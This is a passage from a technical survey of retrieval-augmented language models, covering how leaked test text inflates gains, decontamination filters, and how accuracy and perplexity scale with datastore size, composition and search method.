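Almost the entire gain from retrieval came from tokens that appeared in the retrieved text. At an overlap of 5, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. Retrieval helped some tokens with no overlap and hurt others, and the net effect on them was slightly negative.

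This shows how RETRO uses retrieved text, but not how much of the gain is leakage. For example, the name *Publishers Weekly* would count as overlap, even though the passage containing it was not a copy of the test article. To gain on tokens with no overlap, the generator would have to infer something the passage does not state in the same words, which this model rarely did. The model was also small, and its datastore was about 2.5% the size of RETRO's.

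If shared wording drives the gain, a retriever that looks for shared wording should lower perplexity further. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested this with a similar model of about 630 million parameters. The gain from retrieval had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of shared tokens, but only 0.33 with the similarity of the chunks' vectors. They then replaced vector search with BM25 keyword search, without retraining the generator:

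| Retrieval method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.00 |
| Vector search | 10.87 |
| Vector search, top 1,000 results reranked by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 keyword search | 8.95 |

Reranking helped only a little because the vector search had missed most of the best keyword matches. Only 22% of BM25's top four results were among the vector search's top 1,000.

Changing the search method reduced the loss by another 0.19 without adding any text to the datastore. However, Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured only perplexity. Keyword search was much worse than the trained vector search of Karpukhin and colleagues at finding answers to Natural Questions, so the retriever that gives the lowest perplexity may not be the best for answering questions.

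### Overlap as a training signal

Overlap also affects whether a generator learns to use retrieval at all. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's layers to a 345-million-parameter model and limited how many tokens a training chunk could share with its neighbours. They trained ten versions with different limits, up to all 64 tokens in a chunk. At test time, every version used ordinary neighbours with no limit on overlap.

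When the limit was 32 tokens or fewer, perplexity never fell below about 10. With limits of 38 or more, it eventually fell to about 5.6. Exact match on Natural Questions also improved sharply between limits of 32 and 38. A generator apparently learns to ignore its neighbours if they rarely resemble the text it has to predict.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with another language model's paraphrase of the input chunk. Training reached its lowest perplexity after about 3,000 steps instead of 5,000. That perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1, but accuracy on Natural Questions was about the same. The version with a limit of 32 tokens now also learned to use retrieval, although it took about 5,500 steps. They note that shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, and that word order or the cleaner signal from synthetic text may also matter.

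High overlap in training therefore helps systems like RETRO and is not evidence that test text leaked. Systems that put passages in the prompt of an unmodified generator don't need this training, but leaked test text can still raise their scores.

### Cleaning a trillion-token datastore

Shao and colleagues measured the effect of decontamination on such a system, using Llama-2 7B with MassiveDS, their 1.4-trillion-token datastore. To measure perplexity, they used the first half of a 1,024-token text as the query and scored the generator on the second half. They compared three settings:

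- No decontamination.
- Standard decontamination removes passages with a 13-gram Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 to the test text. For perplexity tests, it also removes any passage that shares 32 consecutive words with the text to be predicted. (One appendix gives this limit as 13.)
- Aggressive decontamination removes any passage that shares 8 consecutive words.

Cleaning the whole datastore again for every test would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers retrieved 1,000 passages per query, removed the contaminated ones and gave the generator the best three that remained. The result is the same as if they had cleaned the datastore first.

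Perplexity was much lower without decontamination and rose as the filter became stricter. Shao and colleagues concluded that the benefit for perplexity comes mainly from shared wording. They found that RETRO's similarity rule was not enough on its own, and that the 32-word rule was critical for removing near-identical passages. Retrieval lowered perplexity even with the 8-word rule. The gain measured under that rule is probably smaller than the legitimate benefit, because unrelated documents often share eight words in a row, for example in a quotation or the full name of an institution.

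Decontamination had little effect on Natural Questions accuracy. It slightly lowered accuracy with small datastores and raised it with the largest. Shao and colleagues think the datastore contains few copies of these questions.

However, the standard filter was unlikely to find such copies. A 20-word question has only eight 13-word sequences, while a 256-word passage has 244, so their similarity can't exceed about 0.03. A question with fewer than 13 words has no 13-word sequences. The aggressive filter is a better test for short questions because it can catch a page that repeats eight words of a question. Accuracy changed little with that filter too. The comparison did not include TriviaQA, whose questions may be more likely to appear on the web with their answers.

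### Exam questions in the training data

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) looked for copied exam questions in a collection of widely used open pretraining datasets, which they used both as a datastore and to train models of 6.4 billion to 77.8 billion parameters. Their filter removed a whole document if it shared 16 consecutive tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 with a question from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They chose these lengths by inspecting matches. Shorter ones removed too many documents with no copied questions, partly because the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a short calculation can take up many tokens.

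A filter matched 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500 to documents in the collection. Removing those documents from retrieval barely changed the gain on MMLU. The gain on MATH-500 shrank noticeably but was still substantial. The filter can miss reworded questions or the same problem in different notation, so some leakage may remain.

The comparison is fairer than most because the models without retrieval were trained on text from the same contaminated collection, so leakage could raise their scores too. In the decontaminated runs, Fang and colleagues cleaned only the retrieved text, which puts retrieval at a slight disadvantage.

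SimpleQA was not decontaminated. The retriever should find documents that state the requested fact, and matching sequences of words can't reliably distinguish those documents from leaked answers.

### Which curves are most affected

RETRO's perplexity on WikiText-103 is the result most affected by leakage, especially with the full datastore. Its C4 curve is also doubtful at the largest sizes, where most of the improvement occurs. The September 2021 articles and the news summaries largely avoid leakage, but Borgeaud and colleagues report results on them only for the full datastore. Those results show that retrieval helps on new text, but not how fast the benefit grows with R.

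The datastore and test articles for the kNN-LM curve, which stops at 3 billion tokens, both come from Wikipedia. Norlund and colleagues cite another study in which shared wording explained much of the kNN-LM's gain. The perplexity curves for MassiveDS are more reliable because Shao and colleagues removed the longest copied passages, but the size of the gain still depends on the length limit they chose.

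Singh and colleagues built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from DCLM, a collection of web pages, using both text from their models' training data and text they had held out. Each smaller datastore is a subset of the larger ones. A random sample of this size is less likely than a trillion-token datastore to contain a copy of any particular question. They also measured perplexity only on the reference answer, which prevents long copied passages from dominating the score.

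Accuracy on Natural Questions and MMLU changed the least, and only slightly, when researchers removed the matching text. The gain on MATH-500 is less certain, because part of it disappeared when they removed the copied problems.

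## Growing the datastore to a trillion tokens

RETRO could search 1.7 trillion tokens, but its developers used the full datastore only to measure perplexity. They tested question answering with a much smaller datastore made from Wikipedia. Shao and colleagues were the first to measure how a trillion-token datastore affects accuracy. There was some reason to doubt that it would help, because Sphere, an earlier web datastore of 90 billion tokens, had not always done better than Wikipedia alone.

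The datastore, MassiveDS, contains 1.44 trillion tokens. About 83% of it is general web pages, and the rest includes scientific papers, code, encyclopedias and books. The retriever, Contriever, is an encoder with 177 million parameters. For each question, the system puts the three best passages into the prompt, followed by five example questions with answers and then the question. The generators are Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and two families of open models, Pythia (1 to 12 billion) and OLMo (1 and 7 billion).

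### Many datastores from one search

To plot a scaling curve, Shao and colleagues tested seven datastore sizes, from 1% of MassiveDS to all of it, with three random samples for each size. Building all of these datastores separately would have meant embedding about six times as much text as MassiveDS contains, and repeating the work after every change to the filters. Instead, they used the same shortcut as for decontamination. They searched the full datastore once, then simulated smaller ones by deleting passages from the 1,000 retrieved for each question. This cut the compute by more than a factor of ten.

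A small example shows why this works. Suppose a datastore has 12 passages, named A to L from highest to lowest score for some question, and a coin toss for each passage decides whether it goes into a half-size datastore. The tosses select B, D, E, H, I and L. A search of the half-size datastore for the best three passages returns B, D and E. Searching the full datastore for the best six passages (A to F) and then deleting those that were not selected also leaves B, D and E. The results match because deleting a passage does not change the scores of the others, so the remaining passages stay in the same order.

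The shortcut fails if fewer than three passages on the list survive sampling. If only B and E of the first six had survived the coin flips, a search of the real half-size datastore would have returned a third passage from further down the ranking, which the short list does not contain. With a list of 1,000 passages and a 1% sample, ten survive on average, and the chance that fewer than three do is 0.27%. For samples of 5% or more, the chance is practically zero. The true risk at 1% is higher because the researchers removed duplicates and contaminated passages from the list before sampling. If 500 passages were left, the chance of failure would be about 12%. Shao and colleagues say that failures were rare in their experiments.

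### Results by task

For Llama-2 7B, the full datastore had the following effect. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

| Test | No retrieval | With MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web pages | 4.09 | 3.50 |
| Perplexity on scientific papers | 7.18 | 6.57 |
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| MedQA | 36.6% | 39.4% |

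Perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew, with no visible levelling off. With the full datastore, Llama-2 7B had lower perplexity than Llama-2 13B without retrieval.

The gains were largest on factual questions. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Llama-2 7B with fewer than 100 billion stored tokens beat Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B, both without retrieval. Pythia-1B matched Pythia-12B without retrieval when given 100 billion stored tokens, and outperformed it with a larger datastore.

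On MMLU, accuracy also rose with datastore size for all three Llama models, but by less, and retrieval never made a smaller model outperform a larger one. On MedQA, only Llama-2 7B, the weakest of the three, improved much as the datastore grew. Shao and colleagues suspected that retrieval helped less on these exams because they require more reasoning than recall and because MassiveDS contains few textbooks and little medical literature.

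Later work gives some support to both explanations. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), a much smaller and more heavily filtered datastore did better on MMLU than MassiveDS, so the choice of text evidently matters. In medicine, however, suitable text was not enough. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues gave five models of 7 to 72 billion parameters access to 16.2 million abstracts of medical papers, a set of medical textbooks and two collections of health questions from the web. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA without retrieval and 84.6% with the abstracts. Its average over three medical exams fell from 82.8% to 80.9% with the best of the four collections. Nourbakhsh and colleagues blame the models' limited ability to use the evidence. Another possible reason is that these models, unlike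 Llama-2 7B, could already answer most of the questions.

A datastore for reasoning problems may need to hold something other than facts, such as worked reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) tests such a datastore, covering mathematics, coding and science problems, with an 8-billion-parameter generator. Accuracy generally rose as the datastore grew from 10% to 100% of its full size. The full datastore gave the best results on competition mathematics and GPQA, but results on a coding test changed little beyond about 25% of full size.

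### More accuracy for the same training compute

Shao and colleagues also compared systems that had used the same amount of compute before answering any questions. For many combinations of model size, training length and datastore size, they plotted accuracy against the total compute used to train the generator and embed the datastore. The best combinations form a frontier, meaning that no other combination reaches a higher accuracy with the same amount of compute or less. They drew one frontier for systems with retrieval and another for models without it.

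Retrieval raised the best performance achievable for a given amount of compute. Embedding all of MassiveDS takes about a quarter of the compute needed to train Pythia-1B, the smallest model in the comparison. Pythia-1B with a 100-billion-token datastore matched Pythia-12B on factual questions using about a twelfth of the training compute.

Training a new model for every combination would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved partway through training. For Pythia, these ranged from one-thirtieth of the way through the 300-billion-token training run to its end. A checkpoint usually performs worse than a model whose training schedule was planned for that length, a problem Hoffmann and colleagues also found in the earlier scaling laws. Both frontiers rely on checkpoints, so some of the error should cancel. But unfinished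 training probably hurts a model without retrieval more, because it has to recall facts that a model with retrieval can read in a passage. If so, the frontiers would exaggerate the benefit of retrieval.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of answering questions, including the search and the longer prompts. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, accepts the comparison as evidence that datastore size is an important resource, but points out that a claim about total cost would also have to include storage, serving and updates.

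The effect of training on how much a model gained from retrieval depended on the task. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Pythia and OLMo had similar frontiers, even though OLMo had trained on better text and up to ten times as much of it. Shao and colleagues conclude that models learn early in training to pick a simple fact out of a passage. On MMLU and MedQA, OLMo gained consistently from retrieval, while Pythia stayed close to random guessing (25% on MMLU, which has four options per question), even with 12 billion parameters and a large datastore. A passage that explains a legal principle is of little use to a model that can't apply the principle to the case in the question, or can't reliably connect an answer with its letter. Shao and colleagues think OLMo's better training data made the difference, but OLMo also trained on more text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of quality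 and quantity.

### Trading parameters for documents

Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, asked how much a datastore has to grow to make up for a smaller generator. They divided 264 million English web pages from the ClueWeb22 collection into 12 shards of about 22 million pages each, and varied the number of shards the system could search from one to 12. The system retrieved ten pages, cut them into chunks, and used a reranker to choose eight chunks for the prompt. The generators were five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

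Besides exact match, Ning and colleagues report F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "John Wilkes Booth" and the model writes "Booth", precision is 1 because all of the model's words are in the reference, and recall is 1/3 because the model gave one of the reference's three words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × ⅓ ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 0.5, while exact match is zero.

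Their catch-up measure, n*, is the smallest number of shards at which a model matches either the F1 or the exact match score of the next larger model using one shard. WebQuestions, in the third column, is another set of real search queries.

| Smaller → larger generator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7B → 4B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4B → 8B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
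| 8B → 14B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, doubling the datastore let the 4-billion-parameter model match the 8-billion one. The Natural Questions results were almost the same with a different retriever, except that the smallest model needed five shards instead of six.

The measure favors the datastore, because the larger model never gets more than one shard. When both models searched the same number of shards, the larger one always did better on Natural Questions. Accepting either exact match or F1 also makes a difference. On WebQuestions, the 0.6-billion-parameter model with nine shards scored 18.09 on exact match, against 18.01 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it fell behind again with 12 shards and never reached the larger model's F1.

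Ning and colleagues report scores that suggest very small models benefit from a larger datastore at least as much as bigger models do, although they conclude that very small models benefit less. The table gives F1 on Natural Questions, with the gain from each doubling of the datastore.

| Generator | 1 shard | Gain, 1 to 2 | Gain, 2 to 4 | Gain, 4 to 8 | 12 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25.37 | 4.53 | 2.82 | 2.00 | 35.56 |
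| 1.7B | 33.44 | 5.41 | 2.23 | 1.04 | 43.14 |
| 4B | 40.27 | 3.89 | 2.17 | 0.58 | 47.89 |
| 8B | 42.42 | 3.17 | 2.57 | −0.12 | 48.73 |
| 14B | 44.26 | 2.70 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 50.43 |

When the datastore grew from one shard to 12, the smallest model gained 10.2 points and the largest gained 6.2. The smallest model also gained the most on the other two sets of questions. It needed more shards to catch up because it was further behind. With one shard, it trailed the second-smallest model by 8.1 points, while the two largest models were 1.8 points apart.

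### A curve that bends on a log axis

Researchers usually plot datastore size on a logarithmic axis, so the curve would be a straight line if every doubling added the same number of points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, F1 was 40.27 with one shard, 44.16 with two, 46.33 with four and 46.91 with eight. The gain shrank with each doubling, from 3.89 points to 2.17 and then 0.58, so the curve flattens even on this axis. Singh and colleagues fitted perplexity gains with a formula that becomes logarithmic for large datastores, but they tested it only up to 20 billion tokens. If perplexity gains shrank in the same way as F1 gains, the formula would overestimate the benefit of much larger datastores.

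Ning and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the questions to test whether each additional shard made a reliable difference. From about the fourth or fifth shard onwards, the 95% confidence interval for the gain usually included zero. The effect of a later shard is much harder to detect because the twelfth enlarges the datastore by only 9%, while the second doubles it. Between five and 12 shards, the 4-billion-parameter model still gained another 1.4 points on Natural Questions, and the 8-billion one gained 2.1 on TriviaQA.

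### Answer coverage

Ning and colleagues explain the curve through answer coverage, which they measure on the eight chunks in the prompt. When asked which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst", the system with four shards found a page that quotes the slogan and names Sprite. Coverage generally rose with datastore size across all three sets of questions.

To test whether the generators also became better at using the retrieved text, the researchers took the questions each model got wrong without retrieval, calculated the share it got right with retrieval, and divided that share by answer coverage. This ratio hardly changed with the number of shards, so accuracy rose mainly because the prompt contained the answer more often.

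The ratio was highest, at about 42%, for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and lower for the largest. The largest model may still be as good at using retrieved text, because the questions it can't answer unaided are probably about more obscure facts. The retriever is less likely to find those facts, but the coverage figure also includes the easy questions.

The first shard brought most of the benefit, letting the models answer 16% to 21% of the questions they had previously got wrong. The second added only 3 to 4 percentage points. Once the datastore has a page that answers a question, another page with the same answer adds little, so further growth helps mainly with questions the datastore doesn't yet cover.

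This can be made more precise with a simplified model. Suppose that m passages in the full datastore answer a question, and that the retriever will find any one of them if it is there. A random sample containing a fraction p of the datastore then covers the question with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

| Passages with the answer (m) | 1% sample | 10% sample | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
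| 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |

A fact that appears in 100 passages is usually available in a 1% sample of the datastore, and the last tenfold increase in size adds nothing. But a fact that appears only once is usually missing until the datastore is nearly complete. The curve therefore flattens early if most questions are about well-known facts. If the questions are spread evenly from common facts to rare ones, each tenfold increase covers about as many new questions as the one before, and the curve stays straight on a log axis.

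Repetition can also help because real retrievers miss some relevant passages. Brill, Lin and colleagues (2001) observed in *Data-Intensive Question Answering* that a larger collection is more likely to state the answer in words close to the question. A search for "Who killed Abraham Lincoln" easily matches "John Wilkes Booth killed Abraham Lincoln", but is less likely to match a passage that calls Booth an infamous assassin and mentions Lincoln only in the next sentence.

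Growth also improves the ranking. A 1% sample keeps one passage in a hundred, so its best three passages would rank at about 100, 200 and 300 in the full datastore. Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer (1999), in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*, derived a rule for this. The share of relevant documents among the top k₁ results from a collection of size n₁ equals the share among the top k₂ from a collection of size n₂ when

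(k₁ + 1)/n₁ = (k₂ + 1)/n₂

The rule held closely for random samples of a collection of about 540,000 documents. Applied to MassiveDS, it implies that the best three passages from a 1% sample are on average as relevant as the best 399 from the full datastore. Searching the full datastore instead returns the top three of those 399. This helps a lot if only a few passages contain the answer, but very little if hundreds do. Madigan, Vardi and Weissman (2003) proved in *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections* that the share of relevant results usually rises with the size of the collection, but levels off for some distributions of scores.

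### When growth adds only distractions

A larger datastore also contains more passages that look relevant but aren't. MassiveDS had an extreme form of this problem until Shao and colleagues removed all passages shorter than 13 words. For the question "who sang i ran all the way home?", the top result had been the fragment "All the Way Home", which matches the wording but doesn't answer the question. Removing such fragments clearly improved accuracy on Natural Questions when the datastore was large.

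Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, isolated the effect of distracting text. They used EnterpriseRAG-Bench, a benchmark with 500 questions about the documents of a fictional company. The smallest version of their collection already contained every document needed for the answers, along with misleading documents chosen for their similarity to the questions. They then added only background documents, growing the collection from 1.7 million tokens to 601 million. The system's score fell from 74.7 to 50.5 with keyword search and from 58.1 to 29.9 with vector search, an average of about 3 points for every doubling of the collection.

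In the experiments on MassiveDS and ClueWeb22, each increase in datastore size added answers and distracting text in roughly equal proportion, and the answers helped more than the distractions hurt. An organisation whose documents already answer its users' questions probably won't see the same gains from adding unrelated ones.

### Why one study found saturation and the other did not

Shao and colleagues describe improvement "without obvious saturation", while Ning and colleagues found diminishing returns after about five shards. These results conflict less than the descriptions suggest.

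To compare retrievers, Shao and colleagues also tested Llama-2 7B with a 10% sample of MassiveDS, about 140 billion tokens. It scored 33.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 26.6% without retrieval and 34.6% with the full datastore. On MMLU it scored 49.2%, compared with 49.3% with the full datastore. If these figures are comparable, the last tenfold increase added only 1.4 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 points on MMLU, so scores may still rise up to the full datastore size, but only slightly. However, the 10% and full-datastore results come from separate experiments with inconsistent perplexities, so the settings may have differed.

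The curve may flatten at roughly the same datastore size in both studies. Ning and colleagues count pages instead of tokens, but if an average page has 1,000 tokens, their five shards hold about 110 billion tokens, close to a tenth of MassiveDS.

The claim of no saturation is better supported for perplexity, which doesn't have the same kind of ceiling as question answering. The datastore either covers a question or doesn't, but a passage with more similar wording can make almost every token of a long text a little easier to predict.

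Several design differences would also make the ClueWeb22 curve flatten sooner. Its system uses eight reranked chunks, while the MassiveDS system uses three passages, so it has a better chance of finding what a question needs in a small datastore. The first shards may also contain more of the popular pages, because Ning and colleagues did not shuffle the whole collection. When they added the shards in reverse order, scores were somewhat lower, but the first shard still brought by far the largest gain. Duplicates may matter too, since Ning and colleagues do not mention removing them. Shao and colleagues found that accuracy on Natural Questions levelled off earlier if they left duplicates in the datastore, because copies of one passage can fill all three places in the prompt.

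Neither study used a generator with more than 14 billion parameters. The frontier models of December 2026 probably encode many of the common facts that a small datastore supplies. For them, more of the remaining benefit of retrieval might come from rare facts, and the curve might flatten at a larger datastore size, but that is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

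## What the datastore holds and how well it is searched

To measure the effect of datastore size, Shao and colleagues drew smaller datastores at random from MassiveDS, so all of them had roughly the same mix of text. When the mix changes, the number of tokens predicts accuracy poorly. The table shows how Llama-2 7B scored when it could search only one MassiveDS source at a time.

| Datastore | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MedQA | MMLU |
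|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 26.6 | 36.6 | 45.8 |
| Code from GitHub | 64.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| Scientific papers (peS2o) | 65.6 | 26.9 | 38.1 | 47.4 |
| Books | 70.5 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 72.6 | 34.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia, 2022 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| MassiveDS | 77.0 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 49.3 |

The 53 billion tokens of code made almost no difference. The 2018 Wikipedia has only about 2 billion words, but it matched the full 1.4-trillion-token datastore on Natural Questions, whose answers come from that version of Wikipedia. On TriviaQA, whose answers come from both Wikipedia and the wider web, the full datastore beat the best single source by 4.1 points. On MedQA, books alone beat the full datastore by only about five of the 1,273 questions.

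With a broad datastore, developers don't need to know in advance which source a question requires, because the retriever mostly finds the relevant ones. For Natural Questions, it returned Wikipedia and web pages more often than their share of MassiveDS would suggest, and for MedQA it did the same with scientific papers.

Shao and colleagues also tried three simple quality filters, which removed very short documents, text whose language was uncertain and strings of punctuation. The filters made little difference, probably because the creators of the sources had already cleaned the data.

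### CompactDS: a smaller, more selective datastore

Lyu, Duan and colleagues filtered much more strictly in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. Their datastore, CompactDS, has 380 billion words in 1.85 billion passages, roughly a third the size of MassiveDS. Most of the reduction came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they cut from 894 billion words to 172 billion. They combined two versions that other researchers had already filtered, C4 and DCLM, and used a classifier to keep only the DCLM pages with high educational value. They then added books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, mathematics, code, forum posts and educational text from PDFs, which web crawls often lack.

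The table shows accuracy with ten retrieved passages. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and AGI Eval consists of questions from exams such as the SAT.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With CompactDS | Llama 3.3 70B | With CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
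| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The larger model gained fewer points, partly because it had fewer wrong answers to correct. On MATH, retrieval removed 17% of the errors of both models. On MMLU Pro, it removed 22% of the smaller model's errors and 18% of the larger one's. On GPQA, retrieval made the larger model worse in all three subjects. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the larger model is much better at step-by-step reasoning. But strong reasoning does not rule out a gain. QwQ-32B, which was trained specifically for such reasoning, improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. All these generators are much weaker than the frontier models of December 2026.

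The single-source results again show that a datastore's size is a poor guide to how much it helps. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.3% across the five tests without retrieval. With three retrieved passages and compressed search, it averaged 50.0% using the 172 billion words of filtered web pages, 51.6% using 8 billion words of mathematics, and 52.2% using all twelve sources. On MATH, the model did better with the mathematics source alone (52.7%) than with the full datastore (50.3%). On MMLU Pro, it did nearly as well with the educational text alone (47.4%) as with the full datastore (47.7%).

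Lyu and colleagues conclude that diversity is critical, and the average score supports this because different tests need different sources. But removing one collection of scientific papers, about 50 billion words, raised the average from 52.2% to 53.0%. Most of that increase came from GPQA, which has only 448 questions.

Some of the gains may come from test questions copied into the datastore. The team removed paragraphs whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to a test question exceeded 70%, but this filter, like those used for RETRO and MassiveDS, can miss a question copied inside a longer text. In a separate experiment, the filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU and raised them on MATH, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of the copies it missed.

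### CompactDS against Google Search

Lyu and colleagues compared CompactDS with a much broader collection by sending the same questions to Google. They extracted the text of the ten results, split it into chunks of up to 512 words and gave the generator the best three chunks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.3% with Google and 55.1% with CompactDS. The gap was widest on MMLU Pro, at 42.8% against 53.1%.

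The comparison put Google at a disadvantage. Many websites blocked the download, and the team removed every paragraph of a search result that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, a far stricter rule than the one for CompactDS. Without this rule, Google scored 46.4% on MMLU Pro, still well below CompactDS. With QwQ-32B, Google and CompactDS scored the same on GPQA Diamond, and Google scored 94.0% on MATH-500 against 93.2% for CompactDS.

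Google also returned useful documents that CompactDS lacks, such as PDF lecture notes and worksheets. But merging its results with those from CompactDS added only about half a point on each of three tests.

### Searching 1.85 billion vectors

An exact search compares the question's vector with every stored vector. CompactDS has 1.85 billion vectors of 768 numbers each, which would take up more than 5 terabytes of memory. Lyu and colleagues therefore use a compressed index called IVFPQ (inverted file with product quantization).

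The inverted file saves time by grouping the vectors into clusters and searching only the clusters whose centres are closest to the question. The search misses any good passage in another cluster.

Product quantization saves space by cutting each vector into short pieces and replacing each piece with the ID of the most similar entry in a codebook of typical pieces. CompactDS uses 256 pieces of three numbers each. The size of the index implies about one byte per piece, so each vector shrinks from 3,072 bytes to about 256, and the index fits into 456 GB of memory.

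Compression can make different passages look the same. In this invented example, the vectors have four numbers, each codebook encodes a pair of them, and the question's vector is (1, 0, 0, 1).

| Passage | Original vector | Compressed vector | Exact score | Compressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7) | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| B | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75) | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7) | 1.55 | 1.50 |

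Passage A is the better match, but the compressed index can't tell it from B.

To measure the loss from compression, Lyu and colleagues ran exact searches on two of their sources. For GPQA questions, the compressed index found 82% of the true top ten passages in the mathematics source and 80% in a collection of scientific papers. Exact search raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points with the mathematics source and made almost no difference with the papers.

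CompactDS also has a second step, which rescores the 1,000 candidates returned by the compressed index using uncompressed vectors stored on disk. When both steps used the same encoder, Contriever, average accuracy was 53.6%, no better than the 53.8% from the compressed index alone. When the second step used GritLM-7B, an encoder with about 40 times as many parameters, accuracy rose to 55.1%. The improvement therefore came from the better encoder, not from undoing the compression. Even an index of 125 GB, about a quarter of the size, gave 54.1%.

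The 456 GB covers only memory. Each GritLM-7B vector has 4,096 numbers, so storing one for every passage would take about 15 terabytes of disk space at two bytes per number. Developers can avoid storing them by recomputing the candidate passages' vectors for each question, which makes the search slower.

### More text, more near misses

Even an exact search can miss the right passage, because irrelevant passages can outscore it and fill the few places in the prompt. As a simple model, suppose only one passage answers a question, and each irrelevant passage independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of outscoring it. The table shows how the probability that the right passage is among the top results falls as the datastore grows.

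| Irrelevant passages | Expected number ahead of the right one | In top 3 | In top 10 | In top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 million | 1 | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.3% | 46% | almost 100% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 49% |

Real questions differ in difficulty, so average accuracy declines gradually. The model also leaves out the new answers that a web datastore gains as it grows, so it applies mainly to facts that appear only once regardless of datastore size.

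Vector search is more vulnerable to this problem than keyword search. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, showed that its performance falls faster as the index grows, and that keyword search can eventually overtake it. Vectors with fewer dimensions produced more false matches. *Aethel* (2026) reports the same pattern in a tiny test with 20 questions about financial documents, where the collection always contained the right passages. As the collection grew from 500 passages to 4,123, keyword search's top-five hit rate fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. Vector search's rate started at 0.84 with 100 passages and fell to 0.45.

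Longer vectors can offset the growth. *AdaWidth* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that at least k competing passages get in the way:

Pr ≤ κ·n^α·k^(−β)·e^(−γm)

Here n is the number of stored passages, m is the number of coordinates the search uses, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the data and the encoder. To keep the bound the same as n grows, m has to grow as (α/γ)·ln n, so every tenfold increase in the datastore requires the same modest number of additional coordinates. The largest collection in these experiments had 2 million passages, about a thousandth the size of CompactDS.

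Part of the problem is that an encoder is trained to pick the right passage from a small set of candidates, but during a search that passage competes with the whole datastore. In *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that the resulting error in the model's probabilities grows at least as fast as ln(n/K), where n is the number of passages in the datastore and K is the number of candidates in training, unless the candidates also get harder. Suppose the right passage receives 99% of the probability in training and the wrong ones share 1%. With a thousand times as many wrong passages of the same kind, the right passage's share falls to 9%. It may still rank first, but one of the wrong passages is much more likely to score higher.

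In the experiments, more candidates improved retrieval, with no sign of levelling off. Choosing harder candidates was less reliable. When half of the candidates were hard, the share of questions in Natural Questions with a correct top result fell from 52.4% to 39.5%.

### How much better ranking could help

A reranker can move up a useful passage that the retriever ranked too low. Shao and colleagues retrieved 500 passages from MassiveDS for each question and reordered them with a small cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and a passage together. They then gave the top three to the generator. This improved accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions at different datastore sizes.

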